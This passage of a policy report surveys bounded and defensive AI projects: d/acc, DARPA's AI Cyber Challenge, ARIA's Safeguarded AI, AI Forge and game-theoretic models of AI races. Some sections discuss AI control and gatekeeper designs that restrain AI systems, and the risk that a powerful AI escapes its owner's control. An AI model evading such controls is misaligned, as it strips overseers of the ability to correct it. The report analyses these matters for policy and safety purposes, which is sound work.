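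**Slow deployment.** A hospital that updates 990 of its 1,000 computers still has ten vulnerable ones, and an attacker may need only one. AI is also finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits' account of a joint project with OpenAI, reports hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects in the first week. By then the team had proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 bug reports. The company's engineers help with the repairs because many maintainers already struggle to separate real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

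IFP thinks that speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity, because AI can help defenders respond as quickly as attackers. That is plausible for a web browser that updates itself every few weeks, but not for a power station whose owner fears that new software will stop the turbines. IFP suggests that government purchasing rules should favour memory-safe software. Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hijacked equipment would give them a stronger reason to update.

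Epidemics work differently, because a city can leave one building unfiltered and still contain an outbreak if the average infected person infects fewer than one other. But filters and far-UVC lamps would take years to install, while a bad pandemic can spread around the world in weeks. IFP therefore thinks parts of biosecurity favour the attacker, and it also wants companies that make DNA to screen orders and customers. A defensive project in biology cannot replace restrictions on dangerous work.

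A government that feels safe from retaliation may be readier to attack. This is a serious concern about missile defence. Buterin also warns that enthusiasm for military technology assumes that the strongest country will usually be in the right. The concern matters much less for defences that everyone can use. If the Great Refactor succeeded, its open-source code would protect computers in Beijing and Tehran as well as in Washington. American intelligence agencies might lose some ways into foreign networks, which would give them a reason to want a narrower project. By contrast, a state that secretly vaccinated its population against a virus it had designed would be extremely dangerous, and a duty to publish would make this harder to do.

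**Central power.** Buterin blames central authorities for several failures during COVID, including the World Health Organization's slowness to admit that the virus was airborne. But IFP would give much of the responsibility to federal agencies, and wants the National Security Agency (NSA) represented on the Great Refactor's advisory board. The NSA also exploits software flaws to spy. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which Bradley and Sastry cite as a reason for their project, used a leaked NSA tool.

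Buterin accepts that d/acc needs shared funding, since a tool that nobody controls is hard to sell. He helped develop quadratic funding, which gives more matching money to projects with many small donors than to those with a few large ones. Critics say it soon becomes a popularity contest, and he acknowledges that it misses the obscure libraries that other software depends on. The Great Refactor would rewrite those libraries, so government funding may suit it better than quadratic funding.

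State funding fits d/acc well enough if the state gives up control of the result, as it does when it pays for open-source code that anyone can copy and change. Disease surveillance is harder to reconcile with d/acc, because the government would keep collecting samples from travellers. Grimm wants federal rules on removing human genetic material before anyone publishes the data. Information defence is the hardest to reconcile with d/acc, because a public office that ruled on what was true would be the kind of central authority that Buterin wants to avoid.

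### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? The Great Refactor must deliver 100 million lines before 2030, and an auditor could count them. But a target in lines rewards the translation of easy code that few people need, so funders should also count how many important systems adopt the new versions, as IFP suggests. The pathogen system would be a permanent service. Its managers could test it by adding harmless marked sequences to samples and measuring how soon the software reported them.

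2. What may it not build or do? Neither proposal includes a list of forbidden work. The Great Refactor would mostly use existing AI models, so it could accept a ban on training general-purpose AI at little cost. Its charter should also forbid it to keep newly discovered flaws secret for others to exploit. The pathogen project needs a rule against creating dangerous organisms to test its detectors.

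3. Who can widen the mission? The non-profit's directors could, and a government that tied its money to milestones could press them to. IFP chose an independent organisation partly so that it could change direction as AI improved, which also makes the mission easier to stretch. The CDC could use its samples for new purposes unless Congress restricted them by law.

4. What money and compute does it have? The Great Refactor would cost $100 million in total, and the pathogen system up to that much every year, which Grimm compares to the price of one F-35 fighter. Neither needs a large cluster of its own. IFP notes that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, 250 times the Great Refactor's budget. A private donor could therefore pay for the code, but only a government can run a surveillance programme across the country's airports.

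5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? Neither plan has an instruction for this, but both projects could carry on with the same task, which would only become more urgent if a rival had better AI for hacking or designing viruses. They would need access to the best models available, or attackers would have better tools than they did. Alarmed officials might also ask the programmers to use their knowledge of old C code against the rival's computers, which is a good reason to keep the project outside the security agencies.

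## Government research programmes for security and reliability

Governments have already paid for several programmes to make software and AI more secure. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that repair software, and Britain's ARIA is funding tools that prove software correct. DARPA has also joined the US National Science Foundation in a programme to make AI dependable enough for national security. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must help hospitals, banks and utilities get AI tools to defend against hackers. These efforts protect different people, and some would help armed forces use AI in combat, though officials describe them all as security work.

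### A contest for machines that repair software

DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final in detail. The lead author and several others work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. The systems spent about 143 hours examining real programs written in C and Java, including the data transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the programs and left a few unaltered so that the systems could look for real ones. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language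 models.

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, as proof that it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on someone else's report of a flaw | 0.5 to 1 |
| A correct grouping of all the findings about one flaw | Up to 7, with an equal penalty for errors |

An immediate answer earned twice as many points as a last-minute one. A system also lost 6% of its score on a task if only 50% of its submissions were accurate, and 13% if only 40% were. The rules rewarded repairing flaws more than finding them, which suits a defensive contest because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is repaired.

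According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although the announcement describes it as a share of those found. The systems repaired about 80% of the flaws they found. They also discovered 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares of planted flaws found and repaired were 37% and 25%, based on 22 found and 15 repaired (DARPA, 2024).

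Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues later tried fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, and found 34 of the 63. A general-purpose coding agent, given proof of each flaw, repaired 33. A system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. But the contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models, which could work out from the code what a valid PDF file or network message had to contain.

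Repairs were less reliable than the headline figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues checked the work of two simple repair agents by hand. Among repairs that had passed every automatic test, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. One repair stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause. Both agents used a language model from February 2025, and current models are much better at programming, so the error rate has probably fallen. But a hospital that installs an automatic repair still needs some assurance that the tests have not missed a mistake.

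### What the repairs cost and who uses the tools

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a mere verdict on a report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models. Divided among the planted flaws they repaired, that is:

$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300 per flaw

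One system working alone might do better, because the seven teams often solved the same problem. But the figure leaves out the cost of building the systems and of having people check the repairs. DARPA had set aside $29.5 million for prizes over the whole contest. The running costs are still low compared with bug bounties, the rewards companies offer for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

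To compete in the final, teams had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million for using these systems on real software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database software SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to accept help. Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices through a partnership with the US health department, but it had to build a new system because it usually lacked the devices' source code.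 Much industrial equipment contains small open-source programs, so its makers may benefit from repairs to those programs without speaking to the teams.

Theori now sells its system, while Trail of Bits works mainly on open-source software. A former Department of Homeland Security official pointed out to Cybersecurity Dive that attackers can download the published tools too. Publishing them was still reasonable, because skilled attackers could already use commercial models to look for flaws, while small software projects had few affordable tools.

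### Safeguarded AI: proof in place of testing

Tests can only show that a program works in the cases someone tried. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to prove that a system behaves acceptably in every case that a mathematical model covers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, describes the parts of such a proof:

- a world model, which describes how the system and its surroundings can change;
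- a safety specification, which states what behaviour is acceptable; and
- a certificate, which is evidence that the system meets the specification, together with a small trusted program, the verifier, that checks it.

A simple example is a controller for a water tank that holds 100 litres. The world model says that up to 5 litres flow in every minute and that an open drain removes 8. The specification says that the tank must never overflow. An AI system proposes to open the drain whenever the tank holds more than 90 litres at the start of a minute. As its certificate, it claims that a tank with no more than 95 litres will never hold more than 95. The verifier has only two cases to check:

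- with the drain closed, the tank starts the minute with at most 90 litres and ends it with at most 90 + 5 = 95; and
- with the drain open, it starts with at most 95 and ends with at most 95 + 5 − 8 = 92.

The claim holds in both cases, so the tank cannot overflow. The AI might have needed a long search to find this rule, but the check is short, so the operator does not have to trust the AI. The operator still has to trust the world model, because if a storm brings in 20 litres a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no error.

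Real systems are much harder to describe. A model of a power grid must include the probabilities of different weather conditions and equipment failures, and the controller may itself be a neural network. The specification might set a limit on how much the controller can raise the risk of a blackout, compared with doing nothing. ARIA funds mathematical languages that can express all of this. It also funds tools that help people read and question specifications, because a proof is of little use if the specification leaves out something important.

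An earlier DARPA programme put mathematically verified software into several vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, but writing the proofs took so much labour that few others adopted the method. ARIA is betting that AI agents can now do most of that work.

### How ARIA changed direction

When ARIA launched the programme in 2024, it had the more ambitious aim of having a "gatekeeper" check an AI system's proposed actions against the world model and the specification. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. It planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

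In November 2025, ARIA cancelled that award shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million went to the proof tools instead.

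The programme also turned from power grids and supply chains towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress disproved the programme's hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can get an equally capable AI without one. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that others build.

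Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power stations and water systems use in place of dedicated wires. In its current call, ARIA asks for teams to build security software in eight-week sprints while a separate partner attacks each result. These attacks are a good test because attackers look for whatever the world model left out. For example, a firewall can block every message its specification forbids and still let an attacker in through a maintenance password.

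ARIA has therefore moved from limiting how AI may act to improving checks on what AI produces. This is more realistic for £59 million, but it does less to address the danger that first motivated the programme, because a verified firewall protects one kind of target from a powerful AI, while a gatekeeper would have restrained the AI itself.

The tools will be open-source or freely licensed by default, while the security products can be proprietary. Dalrymple expected frontier companies to use the tools to train better models, since a proof checker is harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests. The public would benefit if those models wrote safer software. But the training could also improve the models' general reasoning, so the programme, which began as an attempt to contain advanced AI, might speed up its development.

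### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a research programme on AI for national security. They run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. DARPA's report to guide applicants, also titled *AI Forge*, sets out 15 challenges, five in each of three areas.

Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. One challenge is to identify the internal causes of a decision well enough to predict what the system will do under stress. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without looking inside the model. A third is for people to check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

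The second area, AI control, covers methods for keeping AI systems within the limits that people set.

Adversarial robustness is the ability of AI to keep working while someone attacks it. The challenges include limiting the damage from a few malicious files hidden in the training data, resisting an AI attacker that learns from thousands of attempts, and keeping a group of agents working after an enemy takes over one. Researchers would also develop standard measurements so officials could judge whether a system was safe enough to use.

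University teams will lead AI Forge's projects. According to NSF, a non-profit will administer a forum in which universities, companies and officials fund and manage them. Eight frontier AI companies helped settle the list of challenges at a workshop in January 2026, and the programme is meant to give researchers access to frontier-scale models and computing power. Few universities could afford these themselves, and a method that works only on small models would be little use to the armed forces. But the companies also influence what researchers study and may profit from the results.

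Kraprayoon (2025) had proposed a similar partnership a year earlier in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*. Kraprayoon argued that companies have good reason to fix a chatbot that annoys customers, but too little reason to pay for slow, basic research on how AI systems behave. Under the proposal, companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, and the government could use them for any official purpose. The AI Forge report does not say who will own the programme's results, whether researchers may publish them, or how much money the programme has.

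DARPA and its partners plan to revise the challenges every six months, which makes sense in a field where a problem can be solved or become irrelevant within a year. Because of these revisions, the current list is a poor guide to what AI Forge will be doing in 2028. The agencies could add a challenge on targeting as easily as one on medical devices, unless a law or the forum's rules prevented it.

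### AI tools for hospitals, banks and utilities

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 30 days to issue instructions for expanding AI defences. The instructions were to help federal agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate".

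The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and that the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool. Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says the tool helps validate reports and identifies duplicates.

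Sorting reports is less impressive than finding new flaws but probably more useful. AI tools already produce more reports than volunteers can handle, and ten reports of the same flaw take almost as long to handle as reports of ten different flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a similar view among experts, who considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

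Funding is a weakness of the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027. A rural hospital with one computer technician needs not only a notice that a repair exists but also someone to install it. The same analysis warns that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers.

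### The complaint that defenders wait too long

*America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that civilian defenders get the best models too late. It reports that Trump was about to sign an order on 21 May that would have created a voluntary route for federal agencies and infrastructure defenders to use new models up to 90 days early. He withdrew it hours before the ceremony, reportedly because of objections that it could hinder American leadership in AI. The version he signed in June allows up to 30 days of early access.

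Those 30 days are reserved for the federal government. Developers and officials would then choose "trusted partners", who could use a model before its general release. A water company that was not chosen would get the model at the same time as everyone else, including criminals.

CISA had to wait for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got full access only around 10 June and still had no clear guidance from the White House. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force. Experts warned that the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators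 without CISA.

The foundation wants a permanent fast-track process that lets an agency that has approved one version of a model adopt the next without restarting the approval process. Access would begin with a few carefully vetted teams, because each extra user gives someone another chance to steal the model. Unauthorised people had reportedly already gained access to Mythos through an outside supplier. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that most hospitals would still have to wait for access, even with the fast-track process.

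The difference between 30 and 90 days of early access matters most to organisations that can install repairs quickly. A utility that updates its control systems twice a year would be hardly any safer with the longer period, and might gain more from help with installing repairs.

### What "defensive" means here

The four efforts serve different purposes and have different rules about openness.

| Effort | Main purpose | Who receives the results | Are they open? |
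|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Protecting the public | Software projects and their users | Yes |
| Safeguarded AI | Making software and AI controllers dependable | Infrastructure operators, researchers and AI companies | The tools by default, the products not always |
| AI Forge | Making AI usable for military and intelligence work | Defence and intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies | No terms stated |
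| June 2026 order | Protecting government and civilian networks | Federal agencies and infrastructure operators | Repairs can be public, but unrepaired flaws must stay secret |

Repairing SQLite protects everyone who installs the new version, in any country. Making AI more dependable has less predictable effects. If a university team learns to detect when an image recognition system is guessing, a hospital could use the method to send doubtful scans to a doctor, but an air force could also use it to let drones select targets with fewer human checks.

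AI Forge explicitly seeks military use of AI. Its report says national security needs systems that can act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". One of its challenges is to secure AI that keeps learning on the battlefield, and the report states that the benefits of such AI outweigh its risks. If the research succeeds, commanders will use AI in situations where they now consider it too unreliable.

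Making military AI more reliable could save lives, since armed forces are adopting AI anyway and an unreliable weapon is more likely to hit the wrong people. But unreliability is also one reason commanders hold back from using such weapons. AI Forge is better described as military research with civilian benefits than as a defensive programme. Publishing the results would spread the benefits but also help rival armies, so the agencies may well restrict the most useful results.

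The June order is mostly defensive, but it does not forbid agencies to exploit flaws that companies have reported for repair. This matters because the order gives a role in forming the clearinghouse to the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A company that suspected its reports were being used this way might stop reporting flaws, so the clearinghouse needs a clear rule that reports go to the software's makers and to nobody who would use them in an attack.

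### The five questions

1. What must it deliver, and when is it finished? The AI Cyber Challenge had a countable task and ended on schedule. Safeguarded AI must deliver proof tools and verified security software by the end of 2027. AI Forge has no stated end. The June order set deadlines of 30 and 60 days for creating its services, which would then continue indefinitely.

2. What may it not build or do? None of the four restricts the capability of the AI it uses. The contest forced its systems to work on finding and repairing flaws, but did not limit what people do with the published versions. AI Forge rules out no military use. The clearest prohibition in the June order protects developers, since it says that the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

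3. Who can widen the mission? At ARIA, a few managers redirected £18 million after a couple of conversations. In that case they moved the programme towards defence, but they could have gone the other way just as quickly. The agencies behind AI Forge can rewrite its challenges twice a year, and the president can replace his order whenever he likes.

4. What money and compute does it have? DARPA's contest offered $29.5 million in prizes and another $1.4 million afterwards, and ARIA has £59 million. Neither sum could pay for a frontier model. AI Forge would give its researchers access to companies' models and computing power, but its report names no budget. The June order brings no new money.

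5. What is it meant to do if a rival pulls ahead? ARIA has faced a version of this already. When companies' models improved faster than it expected, it stopped trying to build its own AI and concentrated on checking what AI produces. The White House reacted differently to the fear of losing its lead over China: Trump withdrew the May order and then signed one that offered defenders less time. AI Forge has no instruction, but its report ties the research to "American AI dominance", so a Chinese advance would probably bring requests for faster results and more secrecy.

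## Does the argument for decisive advantage defeat a bounded project?

The most serious objection to a bounded project is that a rival whose project has no such limits could use its AI to dominate everyone else. If so, a state that confines itself to science or defence may be unable to protect itself. The objection combines several claims about technology and other governments, some of which are much better supported than others.

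### The argument step by step

1. AI will soon be able to speed up its own development.
2. After that, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive advantage.
3. A hostile state could take that lead, and no treaty would reliably prevent it.
4. Domination by that state would be worse than the dangers of racing.
5. A state that limits its own AI therefore gambles with its security.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to explain how a lead becomes decisive. The American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary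 progress. He thinks the leader could track a rival's submarines and send in swarms of tiny drones to destroy its nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

He also expects an early treaty to fail, because a country that secretly got a few months ahead in AI might gain a decisive advantage. By contrast, Cold War arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained it little.

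*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts much of this but does not conclude that states should race. A later defence of the paper, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), identifies the main danger as "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without human help. A state that reached this stage first might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But they expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds.

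### Weighing the claims

The claim that AI will speed up its own development has the most support. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. It is less certain how much faster progress would become if AI did all the research.

The claim that a small lead would be decisive is weaker. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to stay far ahead, but its rivals could learn from its published models, steal its secret ones or attack its data centres. New weapons also need factories, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

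Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon wrote a chapter on them for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Nobody can test this claim, and a government that feared for its deterrent might act rashly in a crisis even if the deterrent were safe.

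Rendall and colleagues also find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start one. The lack of public evidence is some reassurance, but a secret programme would leave little of it, and a government can change its plans.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that won the race could therefore still lose what it had hoped to protect, though this does not prove that racing is worse than losing.

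### What each bounded design disputes

| Project or proposal | Claim it rejects |
|---|---|
| MAGIC and Bilge's laboratory | That no treaty could stop a hostile state from taking the lead |
| MacAskill's international project | That one state must take the lead alone to keep it from a hostile one |
| LawZero | That winning with powerful AI agents would be safer than losing |
| Defensive acceleration, including the Great Refactor | That a lead in AI would be decisive |
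| CFG's laboratory and EFAI | None directly, but they hope new methods will help Europe to compete |
| FLARE, RAISE and the Genesis Mission's civilian research | None |

The argument is a problem only for limits that cover a country's most capable AI. The projects in the last row use too little money and computing power to affect who leads, so a government could accept every step of the argument and still fund a model of particle collisions.

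### A game with two states

Suppose two states each choose between a bounded project and an open-ended one, without knowing what the other will do. A project counts as bounded only if the state's companies also accept the limits. In illustrative scores, where higher is better, each state gets 3 if both choose bounded projects and 1 if both choose open-ended ones, because racing makes them spend more and take greater risks. The best choice depends on what happens when only one state races.

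| Game | Score of a lone racer | Score of its bounded rival | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Trust dilemma | 2 | 0 | Do the same as the rival |
| Harmony | 2 | 2 | Keep the limits, whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a state's rival keeps its limits, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by keeping its own limits. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by keeping its limits. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same scores after adding the dangers of a race to the case for racing. They then lower the lone racer's score from 4 to 3 because they doubt that a lead would be decisive. Racing is then no longer always the better choice, because a state whose rival keeps its limits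 gets 3 either way.

In the trust dilemma, a state that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, perhaps because it might lose control of its AI. If a state expects its rival to keep the limits, it should keep them too and get 3 instead of 2. If it expects the rival to race, it should also race and get 1 instead of 0. Katzke and Futerman think this game best describes superintelligence.

How much trust does a state need? Let q be the probability that the rival keeps its limits. On average, a state that keeps its own limits gets 3q, and one that races gets 2q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q. Limits are therefore better if:

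3q > 1 + q, or q > 1/2

The state only has to think that its rival is more likely than not to comply. Katzke and Futerman use a score of 10 for mutual restraint and otherwise the same numbers, which lowers the required probability of compliance to one in nine. States with a great deal to lose from a race therefore need much less confidence that their rivals will comply.

The Harmony game is the easiest case because a state does better by keeping its limits whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to trust the rival. Its payoff is 3 instead of 2 if the rival also keeps its limits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races.

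### Which game are the states playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for telling the first two games apart. It compares the gain from racing alone with the shared damage that a rushed AGI might cause. The gain is the increase in a state's chance of finishing first, multiplied by the difference in value between finishing first and second. To take invented numbers, suppose that first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and that racing alone raises a state's chance of finishing first from 50% to 70%:

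(0.7 − 0.5) × (100 − 20) = 16

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected shared damage is 10, but if it is 25, they are in a game like the trust dilemma, and mutual restraint can last.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar turning point for the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk cancels out the benefit of racing against a rival that holds back:

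0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0

Above a certain risk of catastrophe, a state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone. That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. One reader objected that leaders might value victory very highly because superintelligence could help them live much longer.

Both calculations assume that the two governments agree about the danger. Suppose that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and that one government puts the risk at 2% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it may race too because it knows the first will. Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because the more optimistic government will not want to comply until someone persuades it that the risk is higher.

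### What could change the scores

Defences raise the score of a state that keeps its limits while its rival races. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, strong defences might raise the bounded state's score from 0 to 2 and lower the racer's from 4 to 2, because the racer could no longer dominate its rival. Those changes would turn the dilemma into a harmony game.

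Partial defences could lead to a different problem. If the bounded state gets 1.5 but a lone racer still gets 4, each state wants to race only if the other holds back. Each then has a reason to be the first to commit to racing, in the hope that the other will hold back.

Deterrence lowers the racer's expected prize. If sabotage succeeds half the time and leaves the racer with nothing, a prize of 4 is worth 2 on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. Any success rate above 25% would make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, provided the sabotage did not start a war.

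Sharing the benefits makes finishing first less important. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' formula, if the winner promises 20 of its 100 to the loser, first place is worth 80 and second place 40. The gain from racing then falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the shared damage of 10. This works only if the loser believes that the winner will still share them once it has the power to refuse.

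Verification lets each state see what the other is doing, but it doesn't change the scores. That can be enough for cooperation in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state with proof that its rival has complied only learns that it could get 4 by cheating. Enforcement, such as sanctions, would have to lower the score for cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals that would be strong enough.

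Verification becomes more useful if the states face the same choice every year, because each can then punish the other for cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, once trust has collapsed, while states that both comply get 3 each every year. Complying is better if there is more than a one-in-three chance each year that the contest will continue. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI ends the contest, so the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. A treaty should therefore be easier to keep if states start early.

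Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centres and look different from most civilian AI. The data centres are hard to hide, but commercial coding models can also do AI research, so inspectors would have to count the computers and also check what they were doing.

### Would rivals sabotage a racer?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could sabotage the project secretly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. Knowing this, each state would avoid the most threatening kinds of AI research. If the threat works, a state with a bounded project does not have to win a race to avoid domination.

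Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is credible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They answer several critics of the original paper:

- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn months into an enormous gap.
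- David Abecassis warns that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most forecasts allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs.
- Iskander Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. The reply is that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

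The last reply is only partly convincing. A slower race is safer but still a race, and an expensive, well-protected project would alarm other states even more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a system is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI companies made their computers very hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat states had left. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the need for large data centres, so the system could provide extra time but would not last.

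Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly.

Formal analysis gives mixed support. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a game between the United States and China and finds that both would choose sabotage if they played only once, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first make the situation less stable, while shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible. States may therefore be willing to sabotage one another without reaching a stable balance.

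Deterrence also conflicts with some of the defensive projects governments already fund. A verified firewall for a power station could protect an AI data centre just as well, and then rivals could not easily sabotage the AI inside. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a race. A government that pursues both defence and deterrence should therefore give hospitals and water systems the strongest protection, and let rivals inspect its largest AI clusters. Rivals have less reason to attack a project whose limits outsiders can check.

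### Public limits with private competition

A government can also run a bounded public project while its companies compete at the frontier. The United States already does much of this through the Genesis Mission's civilian research and White House support for private AI. The public project need not weaken the country's position, because the companies keep the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues note that private investment already pays for several efforts on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

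But strict limits on every public laboratory would not end the race. A Chinese official assessing the United States would look at its largest data centres and best models, whoever owned them, so the country would still count as a racer in the two-state game.

The combination can still do some good. Every state benefits if its rivals keep control of their AI, so public researchers could share safety methods even with an adversary. Rendall and colleagues compare these methods to permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

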